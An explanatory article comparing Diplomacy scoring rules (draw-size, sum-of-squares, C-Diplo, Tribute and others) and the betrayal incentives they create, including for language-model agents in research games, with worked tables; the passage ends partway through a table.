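# Scoring rules for seven-player Diplomacy and the incentives they give language-model agents

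## How a game of Diplomacy ends and why experiments need a scoring rule

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players. Allan B. Calhamer invented it in 1954, and it went on sale in 1959. Each player runs a European great power in the years before the First World War and spends most of the game negotiating alliances and joint attacks with the others and deciding when to break a promise. The game uses no dice. Researchers use it to study negotiation and strategy in computer programs, and some now have language models play it against one another.

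Many games of Diplomacy end without a winner, especially when an experimenter stops them early. The experimenter must then decide how to score each player's unfinished position. This decision affects how the game is played, because players who know how a draw will be scored choose their allies and targets accordingly.

### The rules of play

The map divides Europe into land and sea provinces. Thirty-four are supply centers, and each center a power owns supports one army or fleet. Russia starts with four centers and the other six powers (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy and Turkey) start with three each, which leaves twelve unowned. Once those are captured, a power can gain a center only by taking it from another power.

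In the full-press game, every turn begins with negotiation. Players may say anything to anyone in private, and under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023) nothing they say or sign binds them. The no-press game has no messages, so players can signal only through their moves. In both versions, players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, so a player who has relied on a false promise finds out too late to respond that turn. Attacking a player with whom one has an agreement, or withholding promised help, is a betrayal that players call a stab.

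All units are equally strong, so no unit can push another out of a province alone. It needs support from a second unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength to the attack. For example, a French army in Marseilles cannot dislodge a German army in Burgundy by itself. With support from an army in Gascony, it attacks with a strength of two against one, and the German army must retreat or disband. If a second German army, in Munich, supports the one in Burgundy, the strengths are equal and the attack fails. The army in Gascony need not be French, because a unit may support any player's unit, and a power with only three or four units will make little progress without such help. To win, a player therefore needs help from opponents who will lose as a result. The Diplomatic Pouch's *Diplomacy and Game Theory* puts this tension at the center of the game.

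Each game year, starting with 1901, has a spring turn and an autumn turn. Centers change owners only after the autumn turn, so a unit that enters a center in spring and leaves it in autumn does not capture it. Players then build or remove units to match the number of centers they own.

### Two endings, and why a solo may be out of reach

A player who owns 18 centers after an autumn turn wins outright, which is called a solo. Otherwise, the players can agree to stop, and everyone still on the board shares equally in a draw. Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008) had only these two endings. The 2023 edition adds two more for groups that set a limit on turns or hours in advance. When the game reaches the limit, the player with the most centers wins, and tied leaders share the victory.

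Eighteen is a bare majority of the 34 supply centers. The original rules required a majority of the pieces on the board, and the 1971 revision replaced that with 18 centers, which annoyed many American organizers of postal games, as Agar recounts in *The 1971 Rulebook*. Calhamer, the game's inventor, defended the number in *Objectives Other Than Winning* (1974) by arguing that a leader with 18 units against a divided 16 can generally go on to conquer everybody. A solo therefore stands for the conquest of the whole board, which the players don't have to play out.

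Getting to 18 is hard and sometimes impossible, because support lets a defender at certain narrow places on the map match the strength of any attacker. *The Gamer's Guide To Diplomacy* (Walker, 1979) gives one of the smallest examples. England keeps a fleet in the Mid-Atlantic, just outside Gibraltar, and supports it from Portugal and the North Atlantic, for a strength of three. Fleets coming out of the Mediterranean can attack it only from the western Mediterranean, North Africa and the south coast of Spain, so their best attack also has strength three, and a tie fails. The fleet in Spain could attack Portugal instead to cancel its support, but that would leave two units attacking the Mid-Atlantic and two defending it, so England can hold the position forever by repeating the same orders.

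A stalemate line is a set of units that no combination of enemy attacks and supports can dislodge. The number of centers behind a line determines which opponents it can stop. England's three fleets, for example, protect four centers, provided no enemy can build fleets in the north. A single opponent would have won long before owning the other 30, but two allies with 15 each cannot win without turning on each other. To deny a solo to a single opponent, the defenders must hold at least 17 of the 34 centers, which leaves the attacker at least one short of the 18 needed to win. Smaller lines can stop only alliances, as Berch also notes in *Stalemate Lines*.

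One stalemate line, running through St. Petersburg, Germany and the Mediterranean, divides the board's supply centers evenly, with 17 on each side. Asal's *The Great Stalemate Line* reports a 2002 search of a database of past games, in which 49 of 158 two-player draws (31 percent) ended with that division. In 34 percent of the 1,840 solos found, the winner owned everything on one side of the line. The line prevents a solo only if the defenders get their units into place in time and, when more than one player is holding it, continue to cooperate.

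Many draws involve no such fortress. Asal describes players who stop because they would rather not fight an ally to the finish, or because any move against a neighbor might let someone else win. Calhamer thought that the great majority of positions that arise are probably draws with best play.

### What the rules leave open

The rules don't specify how many draws a solo is worth. Calhamer saw that players may aim for a draw from the opening if draws are worth a lot, but have less reason to unite against a leader if draws are worth little. The rules also have survivors share equally in a draw without specifying what they share. By a hobby convention that Wilman describes in *The Dialectics of Diplomacy*, a win is worth one notional point and a draw divides that point among the survivors, so each gets more in a three-way draw than in a six-way draw. This convention appears in neither edition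 of the rules.

The rules seem clear that survivors share a draw equally, whether they have ten units or one. Calhamer defended this by arguing that a draw needs the players' consent. If a large power thinks a small one deserves less, it can refuse the draw and try to eliminate it, and if it fails, the small power has earned its share. This argument works well for games that end by agreement. It is much weaker when a game ends at a time limit, because no one has agreed to a draw and the one-unit power may have been a single turn from elimination.

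The rules do not rank the losers of a solo either, but for years some players did, and considered a "strong second", with about ten centers, an achievement in itself, perhaps a better one than a draw. Calhamer answered with the example of a postal game that had reached 17, 11 and 6 centers. The player with 11 could have secured second place by giving the leader one center, for a final count of 18, 10 and 6, but cared only about wins and draws and fought on. The player with 6 would have been happy with second place but could not get it, because any attack on the middle power would have given the leader the game at once. The two joined forces and held out for a three-way draw. If the player with 11 had preferred second place to a draw, the same position would have ended in a solo.

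The remaining case is a game stopped by a time limit. The 2008 rules give it no result. The 2023 rules name a winner but give no way to compare the other players, and they treat a leader with nine centers much like a player who has conquered Europe. Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum* follows the strict view to its conclusion, that because any survivor might still have won, an unfinished game contains no evidence about who played well, apart from the eliminations. The same essay concedes that an expert judging the final board would nearly always rank the players by center count. But center counts leave out the enemies a power makes by growing quickly. In a full game it has to deal with them, while in a game that stops early it can score for its size before doing so.

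### Why tournaments and AI experiments had to answer

Seven friends playing at home can leave these matters unsettled, but a tournament director has to compare players who never met on the same board. Tournament games also have limited time. Renegade Game Studios advises setting aside about four hours. If players use all the time the rules allow for talking and writing orders, four hours gets them little further than the end of 1905. To win by then, a power that began with three centers would have to gain fifteen in five autumns. Tournaments therefore stop games at a set date, and most of the games end in draws. In *How to Play Diplomacy (part 3)*, Baines traces the hobby's scoring systems to these draws and sorts them into those that award points for being part of the draw and those that award points for centers. Baines likes neither, arguing that players settle for survival under a draw-based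 system and grab whatever they can near the end under a center-based one.

The blog series *Tournament Scoring* proposes that a scoring system should change the game as little as possible, right up to the final turn. It is unclear whether any system can do this. Even a rule that awards no points for an unfinished game changes how people play, because it leaves a cautious player with no score to protect.

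Designers of AI systems also had to decide how many draws are worth a win, because a program that learns by raising its average reward, unlike a human player, needs that number before it can start. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained their agent Diplodocus this way. When a game ended in a draw, by agreement or at a turn limit, each player received a share of the score based on the square of its center count. *DipLLM* (2025), which adapts a language model to the no-press game, reports scores under the same rule, along with how often the agent won, had the most centers, survived or was eliminated.

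With language models, the pressure to stop games early comes mostly from cost, since every message and order takes computation. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, ran 20 full-press games for each model they tested, stopped them at 1925, and paid between $15 and $250 per model. They also wrote their own score, which adds up years survived, centers held and a bonus for winning early. Unlike Diplodocus, an off-the-shelf language model can play from instructions alone, and the experimenter can apply the score afterwards. The agent may therefore pursue a different goal from the one the experimenter measures.

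### Scoring rule, stated objective and end year

Three settings shape the result of an experiment, and published descriptions do not always distinguish them. The scoring rule is the formula that assigns each player a score based on how the game ends. The stated objective is the goal given in the agent's instructions. The end year is the game year after which play stops and the experimenter scores the board.

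Calhamer's board of 17, 11 and 6 centers shows the separate effects of the scoring rule, the agents' instructions and the end year. If play stops there, a rule that divides a draw equally gives each survivor a third of the points. For the same game, a rule that divides the points in proportion to centers gives the leader half and the smallest power about 18 percent. If play continues, an agent with 11 centers that has been told to win, or else to draw, should defend the line. If it has been told to finish as high in the table as it can, it could reasonably give the leader the eighteenth center and take a safe second place, whatever formula the experimenter later applies. The leader is one center short of a solo win, so moving the end year back by one may turn a draw into a solo. If the agents know the end year, it will influence their play well before it arrives.

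An experimenter who changes two of these settings at once and sees more betrayals cannot tell which change produced them.

### Constant-sum scores

A scoring rule is constant-sum if the seven players' scores add up to the same total however the game ends. Whatever one player gains, the others must then lose between them. (Zero-sum is the case where the total is zero, and for incentives the difference is immaterial.)

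The squared shares that Bakhtin and colleagues used always add up to one, so they are constant-sum. Unlike the players in a two-player constant-sum game, two allies can both gain, as long as the other five together lose the same amount. This is why *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) can describe the game as zero-sum and still treat coalitions as essential to it. Strictly, though, whether the board game is constant-sum depends on the scores given to its endings. Solo-only scoring, which gives one point for a solo and nothing for any other result, is not constant-sum, because the seven scores add up to one if somebody wins and to zero if nobody does.

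The score that Duffy and colleagues devised is not constant-sum either. Suppose Italy is down to two centers in 1910, in a game that stops in 1925. If France takes both, it gains two points, while Italy loses those two and the fifteen it would have earned by surviving to the end. Nobody receives the fifteen. If France takes only one center, it forgoes one point and Italy keeps sixteen. Under a constant-sum rule, everything Italy keeps would come out of the other six players' scores. Here most of it does not, so a stronger player gives up little by sparing a weak one, and the weak player has much more to gain by begging for mercy. Duffy and colleagues computed the score only for the model under test, which always played France, so the seven-player total did not affect their ranking. The total would matter in an experiment that told all seven agents to maximize that score.

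## The main scoring rules applied to one final board

Every Diplomacy scoring rule must cover both games that end with a solo and games that end without one. Two rules can share a name and score draws identically but give the losers of a solo different scores. Tournament organizers have combined solo and draw scoring in many ways. World Diplomacy Database's *Scoring System* lists about fifty named systems, seven of them versions of one French rule, C-Diplo. Most of the fifty combine a few simple formulas, which are easiest to compare on a single board.

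*Tournament Scoring* uses a game from the website Playdiplomacy that stopped with England on 12 centers, Russia on 9, Turkey on 8 and Italy on 5. Austria, France and Germany had no centers left. The scores below are out of 100, except for a few tournaments that use larger totals.

### Solo-only and draw-size scoring

Solo-only scoring gives 100 for a solo and 0 for everything else, so all seven players on this board score 0. Its defenders appeal to the rulebook. In the fall 2020 issue of the hobby magazine Diplomacy World, David Maletsky argues that the solo is the object of the game, and that this is no more open to debate than how a knight moves in chess. He accepts other formulas only as tiebreakers, because most players in a tournament would otherwise tie at zero. Experimenters have the same problem, since after twenty games without a solo, a model that survived every game has the same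 score as one that lost all its centers every time.

Draw-size scoring also gives 100 for a solo, but in a draw each of the n survivors gets 100/n. Here that is 25 each, whether the survivor is England with 12 centers or Italy with 5. This is the hobby's one-point convention on a scale of 100, and *Tournament Scoring* credits it to Calhamer. Online it is often called "winner takes all". Diplomacy World's *How exactly does it work?*, which explains a rating system for an internet Diplomacy site, uses that name for a rule that gives 1 for a win and 1/n for an n-way draw. The name makes draw-size scoring easy to confuse with solo-only scoring, under which the same draw is worth nothing.

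Supporters of draw-size scoring can cite the rulebook's equal shares. Calhamer also argued that equal credit gives the smallest power a reason to keep fighting. This helps the larger survivors too, because the collapse of a small ally can let the leader win. *Tournament Scoring* lists cautious play and frequent ties as the drawbacks. For example, a player with one solo, a player with two two-way draws, and a player with one two-way and two four-way draws all finish on 100 points.

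A scoring system can give each player in an n-way draw more than 1/n of the points for a solo. Birsan (2003), in *North American Face to Face Tournament Scoring Systems*, reports that ARMADA, a Colorado tournament, awards 104 points for a solo, 80 to each player in a two-way draw, 56 in a three-way and 40 in a four-way, before a deduction that depends on the year the game ended. Two players who draw therefore earn 160 points between them, well over the 104 for a solo, and a player earns more from two three-way draws than from a solo and an elimination.

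Manus Hand's system for ARMADA also gives smaller survivors slightly more than larger ones. Eber Condrell, in Diplomacy World (2024), recalls Hand's explanation that the player with one center stopped a solo, while the player with 17 failed to achieve it. Condrell had made fun of this for years but came to think it consistent, because if the aim is to be in a small draw, surviving on one center while everyone else wants you out is quite an achievement.

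### Center-count and sum-of-squares scoring

In its simplest form, center-count scoring gives a player with c centers 100 × c/34 points. England gets 35.3, Russia 26.5, Turkey 23.5 and Italy 14.7. If play stops before every center has an owner, the scores add up to less than 100 unless the experimenter divides by the number of owned centers instead of 34.

Condrell prefers centers to draw size as a measure of success. *Tournament Scoring* credits the rule with fewer ties and livelier games, but objects that it makes the game about collecting centers, where surviving with one center is hardly better than elimination.

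Sum-of-squares scoring gives each player 100 times the square of their center count, divided by the sum of all seven players' squares. On this board the squares are 144, 81, 64 and 25, which add up to 314, so England gets 45.9, Russia 25.8, Turkey 20.4 and Italy 8.0. England gets 10.6 points more than under the simple center count. Most of that comes from Italy, which loses 6.7, and Russia's score hardly changes.

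The World Diplomacy Database credits one squares system to John Cain in 1999. Brandon Fogel wrote in the spring 2020 issue of Diplomacy World that sum-of-squares had replaced draw-size as the most popular system in North America, because many players thought it made games more exciting and rewarding.

Squaring can make a good draw worth a large part of a solo. If England takes one more center from Russia, its score rises to 52.5, and *Tournament Scoring* points out that two such draws are worth more than a solo. The highest possible score without a solo is 85.5, which a leader with 17 centers gets when six opponents divide the other 17 as evenly as possible. The smallest survivor of a 17-16-1 draw gets 0.2. One contributor to *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring*, a forum discussion, refuses to play under sum-of-squares because the results are so unequal.

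Players also disagree about whether unequal shares break the rules. In *Moderate scoring systems* (JECE and RoganJosh, 2022), JECE says that sum-of-squares violates the instruction that survivors share a draw equally. RoganJosh gives that instruction little weight, arguing that Calhamer expected most games to end in solos and did not foresee how much stalemate lines would matter. This reading of Calhamer is doubtful, because he thought most positions were probably draws with best play.

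A formula Calhamer devised for a tournament in 1974 is better evidence that he did not want equal shares in every unfinished game. In *The National Diplomacy Championship Finals 1995*, Agar adapted it for games stopped at an agreed year. The formula divides each player's centers by the number that player still needs to reach 18, then shares out 100 points in proportion to the results. England has 12 centers and needs 6, which gives 2. Russia has 9 and needs 9, which gives 1. Turkey's figure is 0.8 and Italy's is 0.38. The scores are 47.8, 23.9, 19.1 and 9.2, close to those under sum-of-squares.

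Scores under Calhamer's formula and sum-of-squares diverge as the leader gets close to winning. When three powers hold 17, 11 and 6 centers, Calhamer's formula gives the leader 89.1 points and sum-of-squares gives 64.8. Agar favors Calhamer's formula because 12 centers can be a strong position or a poor one, depending on the opposition. In Agar's examples, a power with 12 centers earns 50 points when the next power has 8, but 19 when another power has 16. Scoring in proportion to centers would give it 35.3 points in both cases.

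### C-Diplo and other rank-based rules

C-Diplo, which the World Diplomacy Database credits to Bruno-André Giraudon, mainly rewards a player's place in the final order. According to Harris's *C-Diplo*, each player gets 1 point for playing and 1 for each center, plus a bonus of 38 for first place, 14 for second or 7 for third. Tied players share the bonuses for the places they occupy. A soloist gets 100 points and everyone else gets nothing.

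On the example board, England gets 1 + 12 + 38 = 51 points, Russia 1 + 9 + 14 = 24, Turkey 1 + 8 + 7 = 16, and Italy 1 + 5 = 6. The three eliminated powers get 1 point each for playing, which brings the total to 100.

Under C-Diplo, finishing first matters far more than how many centers a player holds. A player who leads alone with six centers gets 45 points, while two players tied on 17 split the bonuses for first and second place and get 44 each. (Harris prints 39 for that tie, which fits a later version with a first-place bonus of 28.) If England had 11 centers and Russia 10, and England lost one to Russia, they would swap scores of 50 and 25. England would lose only 6.8 points from the same change under sum-of-squares, and 2.9 under a simple center count.

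Harris likes C-Diplo because the scores are easy to add up and the goal is obvious. French tournaments ended each game after the 1907 game year, about three and a half hours in. Harris thinks this suited beginners, who could finish one center behind an expert ally and feel they had nearly won. Harris also found that players joined forces to pull back whoever was ahead, as Calhamer remembered from the first test games. These are one enthusiast's impressions, and the short games may explain what Harris saw as much as the scoring does. The usual complaint about C-Diplo is that a third player can decide who finishes first by giving away centers on the last turn.

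A rank-based rule can also spread points much more evenly. *Tournament Scoring* describes one that gives 7,000 points for first place, 6,000 for second and so on down to 1,000 for seventh, plus one point per center. Eliminated players are ranked by how long they lasted. England scores 7,012 and Russia 6,009. When the seven scores are scaled to total 100, the four survivors get about 25, 21, 18 and 14, and the first player eliminated still gets 3.6. Soloists go into a separate tier above everyone else, so no number of draws can overtake a solo.

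In *Diplomacy is a Race!*, Agar proposes a table that scores players by place first and then by centers. It gives England 87 points, Russia 48, Turkey 39 and Italy 29. Agar's argument for the table applies to any rule based on the final board. Some tournaments instead added up each player's centers year by year, and Agar gives the example of a game that France finished on 15 centers and Turkey on 10. Over eleven years Turkey's counts add up to 87 and France's to 86, so Turkey comes first despite being clearly behind at the end. Agar accepts that scoring only the final board encourages players to grab centers on the last turn, but thinks this is fair as long as everyone knows when the game will stop.

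### Hybrids and Tribute

Hybrid rules give points for being in the draw and add points for centers or rank. DixieCon, a North Carolina tournament in Birsan's survey, gives 270 points for first place, then 70, 50, 34, 20, 10 and 0 for the other places, plus 4 points per center. Players in a draw split the points for their places equally. On the example board, the four survivors get 106 points each before centers and finish with 154, 142, 138 and 126. The draw still accounts for most of each score, but players who would tie under draw-size scoring no longer do.

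The North American Diplomacy Federation's *World DipCon 2025 Tournament Rules and Scoring* (2024), written for the 2025 world championship, puts more weight on centers. Each survivor gets 10 points per center plus an equal share of 60 points, and a sole leader gets 2 more points for each of its centers. England scores 159, Russia 105, Turkey 95 and Italy 65. Eliminated players get one point for each year they played.

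Another kind of hybrid raises the very low scores that sum-of-squares gives to survivors with few centers. *Diplomacy Tournament Scoring System* replaces c² with c² + 4c + 16. England's score falls from 45.9 to 37.0, while Italy's rises from 8.0 to 10.9. The one-center survivor of a 17-16-1 draw gets 2.6 instead of 0.2. The formula also reserves a share for each eliminated player but does not award it, so the survivors' scores on the example board add up to only 91.5.

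*Tournament Scoring* objects to hybrids in general because players can't tell whether to play for a draw or for centers. Complicated formulas also make it hard for players to work out their scores during a game, which some organizers wanted. Birsan reports that the Origins tournament described its system only vaguely so that players could not calculate exactly what they needed.

Tribute is a hybrid system that Fogel introduced in 2020 after working on it with other members of a Chicago club. Fogel wanted to give small powers something to play for and a reason to attack the leader instead of each other. In a game without a solo, each player gets 1 point per center, and the survivors divide another 66 points equally. Every other survivor then gives the leader 1 point for each center the leader holds above six, up to that survivor's full share of the 66. Six is the fewest centers a player can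 hold and still be the sole leader when every center is owned.

England is six centers over the limit, so Russia, Turkey and Italy each give it 6 points. The four survivors also split 66 points equally, getting 16.5 each. England therefore scores 12 + 16.5 + 18 = 46.5, Russia 9 + 16.5 − 6 = 19.5, Turkey 18.5 and Italy 15.5. Russia would gain one point by taking a center from Turkey, but two by taking one from England, because it would also give England one point less.

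To support the design, Fogel calculates how much a player would gain from one more center in every possible division of the centers short of a solo, and averages the results. Under draw-size scoring and C-Diplo, small powers almost always gain more by taking centers from each other than from the leader. Sum-of-squares gives them a little more incentive to take centers from the leader, and Tribute gives them more still. The averages count every division as equally likely, although real games reach some far more often than others. They also measure what players would gain, which may differ from what players do.

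| Rule | England (12) | Russia (9) | Turkey (8) | Italy (5) | Each eliminated player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo-only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw-size | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Center-count | 35.3 | 26.5 | 23.5 | 14.7 | 0 |
| Sum-of-squares | 45.9 | 25.8 | 20.4 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Calhamer's 1974 formula | 47.8 | 23.9 | 19.1 | 9.2 | 0 |
| C-Diplo | 51 | 24 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Tribute | 46.5 | 19.5 | 18.5 | 15.5 | 0 |

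All of these rules except solo-only and draw-size scoring rank the four survivors in the same order, but the gaps between the scores differ from rule to rule. Italy's score is a third of England's under Tribute and less than an eighth under C-Diplo.

### A solo on a second board

Calhamer's postal game ended in a draw with 17, 11 and 6 centers. If the second player had given the leader one center, the leader would have won a solo, with the centers at 18, 10 and 6. Comparing the two results shows how the rules differ once somebody wins.

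Solo-only, draw-size, sum-of-squares, C-Diplo and Tribute all give the winner 100 and the others 0. For sum-of-squares, an analyst has to remember to apply a separate clause to get this result, because the squares alone would give the three players 70.4, 21.7 and 7.8.

Center-count scoring has one version in which a solo winner takes everything and another, known online as points per supply center, in which the losers keep points for their centers. According to JECE, the second version on webDiplomacy, a site where players stake points on each game, gave the winner 9/17 of the pot, the share for exactly 18 centers. The other survivors divided the remaining 8/17 in proportion to their centers. The limit stopped a winner from delaying the final move to collect a few more centers. A winner with 20 centers, against opponents with 9 and 5, would still get 52.9% of the pot, and the others would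 get 30.3% and 16.8%.

| Rule | Draw at 17-11-6 | Solo at 18-10-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Center-count, solo takes all | 50.0, 32.4, 17.6 | 100, 0, 0 |
| Center-count, losers keep points | 50.0, 32.4, 17.6 | 52.9, 29.4, 17.6 |
| DixieCon | 198, 174, 154 | 342, 110, 74 |
| World DipCon 2025 | 224, 130, 80 | 400, 40, 24 |

The eighteenth center adds 50 points to the leader's score if a solo winner receives all the points. If the losers keep their points, it adds only 2.9, the same as any other center, and the third player's score doesn't change.

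JECE argues that losers should get points because players who stand to lose everything will settle for a draw too early instead of trying to win. JECE would still divide draws equally. Under that version, a runner-up who holds 12 centers when another player solos gets 35.3 points, more than the 33.3 for a three-way draw. Another participant in the discussion objects that such a rule rewards large powers for letting somebody else win. WebDiplomacy no longer uses it, according to *Scoring systems and what they mean*.

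Some tournaments compromise by still giving other players points after a solo. NADF awards survivors only 4 points per center. DixieCon gives them much more, and Birsan calculates that a runner-up with 16 centers gets 134 points for losing to a solo, slightly more than a player with 11 centers gets for a five-way draw. Versions of C-Diplo also differ on this. BoruCon, an Irish version used at an earlier world championship, gives the soloist 89 points and lets the other players keep two points for each year they survived.

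### Properties of each rule

A rule can give points to the losers of a solo and still be constant-sum. DixieCon's seven scores add up to 590 if every center has an owner, because the points for places total 454 and the 34 centers are worth 4 points each. The World DipCon 2025 total changes with the leader's center count and the way the game ends. In the table, "yes" under constant-sum assumes that all 34 centers have owners, though draw-size and sum-of-squares scoring are constant-sum even without this condition. C-Diplo's total of 100 also requires that at least three players survive or that the eliminated players share the third-place bonus.

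| Rule | Constant-sum? | Do small survivors count? | Bonus for the leader in a draw? | Does a solo erase the other scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo-only | No | No | No | Yes; they are always 0 |
| Draw-size | Yes | Yes, as much as large ones | No | Yes |
| Sum-of-squares | Yes | Very little | No separate bonus, but squaring favors large powers | Yes |
| Center-count, solo takes all | Yes | In proportion to centers | No | Yes |
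| Center-count, losers keep points | Yes | In proportion to centers | No | No |
| C-Diplo | Yes | Very little, unless they finish in the top three | Yes, 38 points | Yes |
| Tribute | Yes | Yes, through an equal share of 66 points | Yes, paid by the other survivors | Yes |
| DixieCon | Yes | Yes, through the shared draw points | No | No |
| World DipCon 2025 | No | Yes, through an equal share of 60 points | Yes, 2 points per center | No, but it reduces them |

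## When betraying an ally pays

Alliances in Diplomacy tend to last until one member sees a chance to do better alone. In The Diplomatic Pouch, David Rosen observes that games with three evenly matched powers often end in a draw, because each player weighs a three-way draw against the chance of winning and the risk of elimination. The scoring rule sets the value of each result, so it determines how likely a win must be to justify an attack.

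### The break-even probability

Suppose a player expects a draw if the alliance holds. Betraying the ally leads to a solo with probability p, and otherwise to a draw from a worse position. Let S be the player's score for a solo, D the score for the draw with the alliance intact, and F the score for the worse draw, the fallback. Betrayal then earns pS + (1 − p)F on average, and loyalty earns D. The two are equal when

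p = (D − F) / (S − F)

Betrayal earns more on average if the real chance of a solo is higher than this fraction. The numerator is what the player loses if the attack fails, and the denominator is the difference in score between success and failure.

For example, allies A and B hold 13 centers each and C holds 8. A needs five more centers for a solo and attacks B to get them. If the attack fails, B and C push A back, and the game ends with A on 9, B on 14 and C on 11. The table gives A's scores and the break-even probability under each rule. The last column assumes instead that half of the failed attacks end in a solo for B.

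| Rule | Draw at 13-13-8 | Failed betrayal | Solo | Break-even p | Break-even p if B solos after half the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo-only | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw-size | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Center-count, solo takes all | 38.2 | 26.5 | 100 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Tribute | 38.5 | 23 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Sum-of-squares | 42.0 | 20.4 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| C-Diplo | 40 | 17 | 100 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
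| Center-count, losers keep points | 38.2 | 26.5 | 52.9 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Solo-only and draw-size scoring both give a break-even of zero, so any chance of a solo is worth taking. Under solo-only scoring, A's draw was worth nothing. Under draw-size scoring, it was worth a third of the points, and A still gets that third after losing four centers.

Under sum-of-squares, a failed attack cuts A's score by more than half, so the attack needs about a 27 percent chance of success to break even. Under center-count scoring, the same failure lowers A's score less, because the score falls only in proportion to A's centers. But if the losers of a solo keep their points, the winner gets only 18/34 of the total, so A risks four centers to gain five and needs a 4/9 chance of success to break even.

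The score for a failed betrayal greatly affects when betrayal is worthwhile. *Proposed DipCon Scoring System*, by Burgess, gives 100 points for a win and 50 to each player in a two-way draw, with a deduction for the larger player. Survivors who are not in the draw, or who lose to a solo win, get three points per center. In one of Burgess's examples, England has 17 centers, Russia 10, Turkey 5 and Austria 2. Russia can share a two-way draw with England for 50 points, or attack its allies Turkey and Austria and try to reach 18 centers first. If England wins that race with Russia on 16, Russia still gets 48 points. Attacking therefore gives Russia a higher expected score if its chance of winning is above 2/52, or about 4 percent. If the losers of a solo win got nothing, that threshold would be 50 percent.

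### When failure lets the ally win

A failed betrayal can also leave the former ally strong enough to win. In the last column of the table, half of the failures end this way, and A's fallback is the average of the two results. Under draw-size scoring, the fallback drops from 33.3 to 16.7 points, so A now risks points by betraying and needs a 20 percent chance of success to break even. Under sum-of-squares, the fallback is only about 10 points, and the break-even chance rises to 35 percent. Under solo-only scoring, the break-even chance stays at zero because a draw and a loss are worth the same. Where losers keep their points, it stays at 44 percent if A still has nine centers when B wins, and rises to 50 percent if A has only seven.

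If B wins whenever A's betrayal fails, and the winner takes all the points, A breaks even when the chance of success equals A's share of the original draw. That share is 33 percent under draw-size scoring, 38 percent under center-count and 42 percent under sum-of-squares.

Players in the JECE and RoganJosh discussion disagree about how much such losses discourage attempts to win. The calculation gives some support to JECE's argument for letting the losers of a solo keep points. The version JECE prefers still divides draws equally. Under it, an attempt on this board breaks even at a 15 percent chance of success, compared with 20 percent under draw-size scoring, if half the failures let B win and A keeps nine centers.

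The argument works less well when two players hold 17 centers each and one of them must win if they fight on. Under both rules, a player then needs a 50 percent chance of winning to break even. Compared with a draw, the loser loses 50 points under draw-size scoring and 2.9 under JECE's version, and the winner gains the same amount. Only a player who dislikes risk would behave differently under the two rules. One contributor to *Drawing is the new winning?* recommends sum-of-squares as a way to avoid 17-17 draws, but that rule also gives each player 50 points for such a draw, so if it helps, it must do so earlier in the game.

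Pyxxy, another participant in the webDiplomacy discussion, thinks the players' attitude matters more than the scoring rule, and RoganJosh agrees. Pyxxy says that people in no-press games try for solos all the time. Burton, in *The Statistician*, found that 58.8 percent of 4,878 no-press games ended in a solo, compared with 46.7 percent of 5,492 full-press games. This fits pyxxy's impression, but players who can't talk also find it harder to organize a defense, which may contribute to the difference.

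Betraying an ally can improve a player's score even if the bid for a solo fails. *Scoring Draws* gives the Austrian player's account of a game in which France betrayed Germany, quickly reached 14 centers and seemed almost certain to reach 17. The other five survivors stopped fighting each other and formed a stalemate line just in time. Under draw-size scoring, France would get only a sixth of the points, because its attack had given five opponents a reason to keep each other alive. Under sum-of-squares, France would get at least 62 points if it finished on 17, however the others divided the remaining centers. A player who expected less than that from the alliance would gain by attacking, even with no chance of a solo.

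### Small grabs and bids for a solo

The break-even figures seem to contradict what tournament players report. Brandon Fogel writes in Diplomacy World that draw-size scoring encourages players to find a good ally quickly and keep that ally all game, while sum-of-squares encourages them to break the alliance midway and collect centers. Yet on the 13-13-8 board, a bid for a solo breaks even at a 27 percent chance of success under sum-of-squares and at almost zero under draw-size scoring.

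Many betrayals aim for a small gain rather than a solo win. Hazelton's *To Stab or Not To Stab?* distinguishes a "big" stab, which breaks a long alliance and leads to a win, from a "little" one, such as Italy moving into a province it had agreed with France to leave empty. Hazelton thinks big stabs are rare, partly because many players make a minor gain and then go back to their old friendships.

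Suppose A takes one center from B and the game ends at 14-12-8. A gains nothing under draw-size scoring, 2.9 points under center-count and 6.5 under sum-of-squares. It gains 13 points under C-Diplo and 13.5 under Tribute, because it no longer shares first place.

These gains are small compared with a solo, so a grab that risks the same collapse to nine centers needs a much higher chance of success. Replacing S in the formula with A's score at 14-12-8 gives break-even probabilities of 80 percent under center-count, 77 percent under sum-of-squares, 64 percent under C-Diplo and 53 percent under Tribute. Under draw-size scoring, a grab that leads to neither a solo nor a smaller draw is never worth the risk. A is most likely to reach the break-even probability when B has no time to respond, which is one reason the end year matters.

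Players' accounts fit this pattern. In the JECE and RoganJosh discussion, a newcomer to sum-of-squares complains that strong powers have a huge incentive to fight over centers that don't help with a draw or a solo. In *Tournament Diplomacy Player Guide*, Birsan (2004) reports that alliances change more often in short games, as players worry about even the smallest difference in size. Birsan adds that a player who ignores the tournament's scoring can be a valuable ally in such a game, because they are less likely to attack over a center or two.

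At Dixiecon, points for the draw make up most of a survivor's score. At the start of a game there, a reporter for Grantland's *The Land of 10,000 Takes* received an offer of an alliance and a shared draw at the end. This is one anecdote, but Fogel associates this kind of bargain with draw-based scoring.

### Whom each rule makes worth attacking

A rule can also make one victim more valuable than another. If England has 12 centers, Russia 9, Turkey 8 and Italy 5, England's sum-of-squares score rises by 6.6 points if it takes a center from Russia, but by 5.4 if it takes one from Italy. England's own square grows from 144 to 169 in both cases, but the rule divides it by the sum of all players' squares. That sum is smaller after an attack on Russia, because Russia's square falls by 17 when it drops from 9 centers to 8, while Italy's falls by only 9 when it drops from 5 to 4.

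The table shows how many points England and Russia gain by taking one center from each possible victim.

| Rule | England takes from Russia | England takes from Turkey | England takes from Italy | Russia takes from England | Russia takes from Turkey | Russia takes from Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
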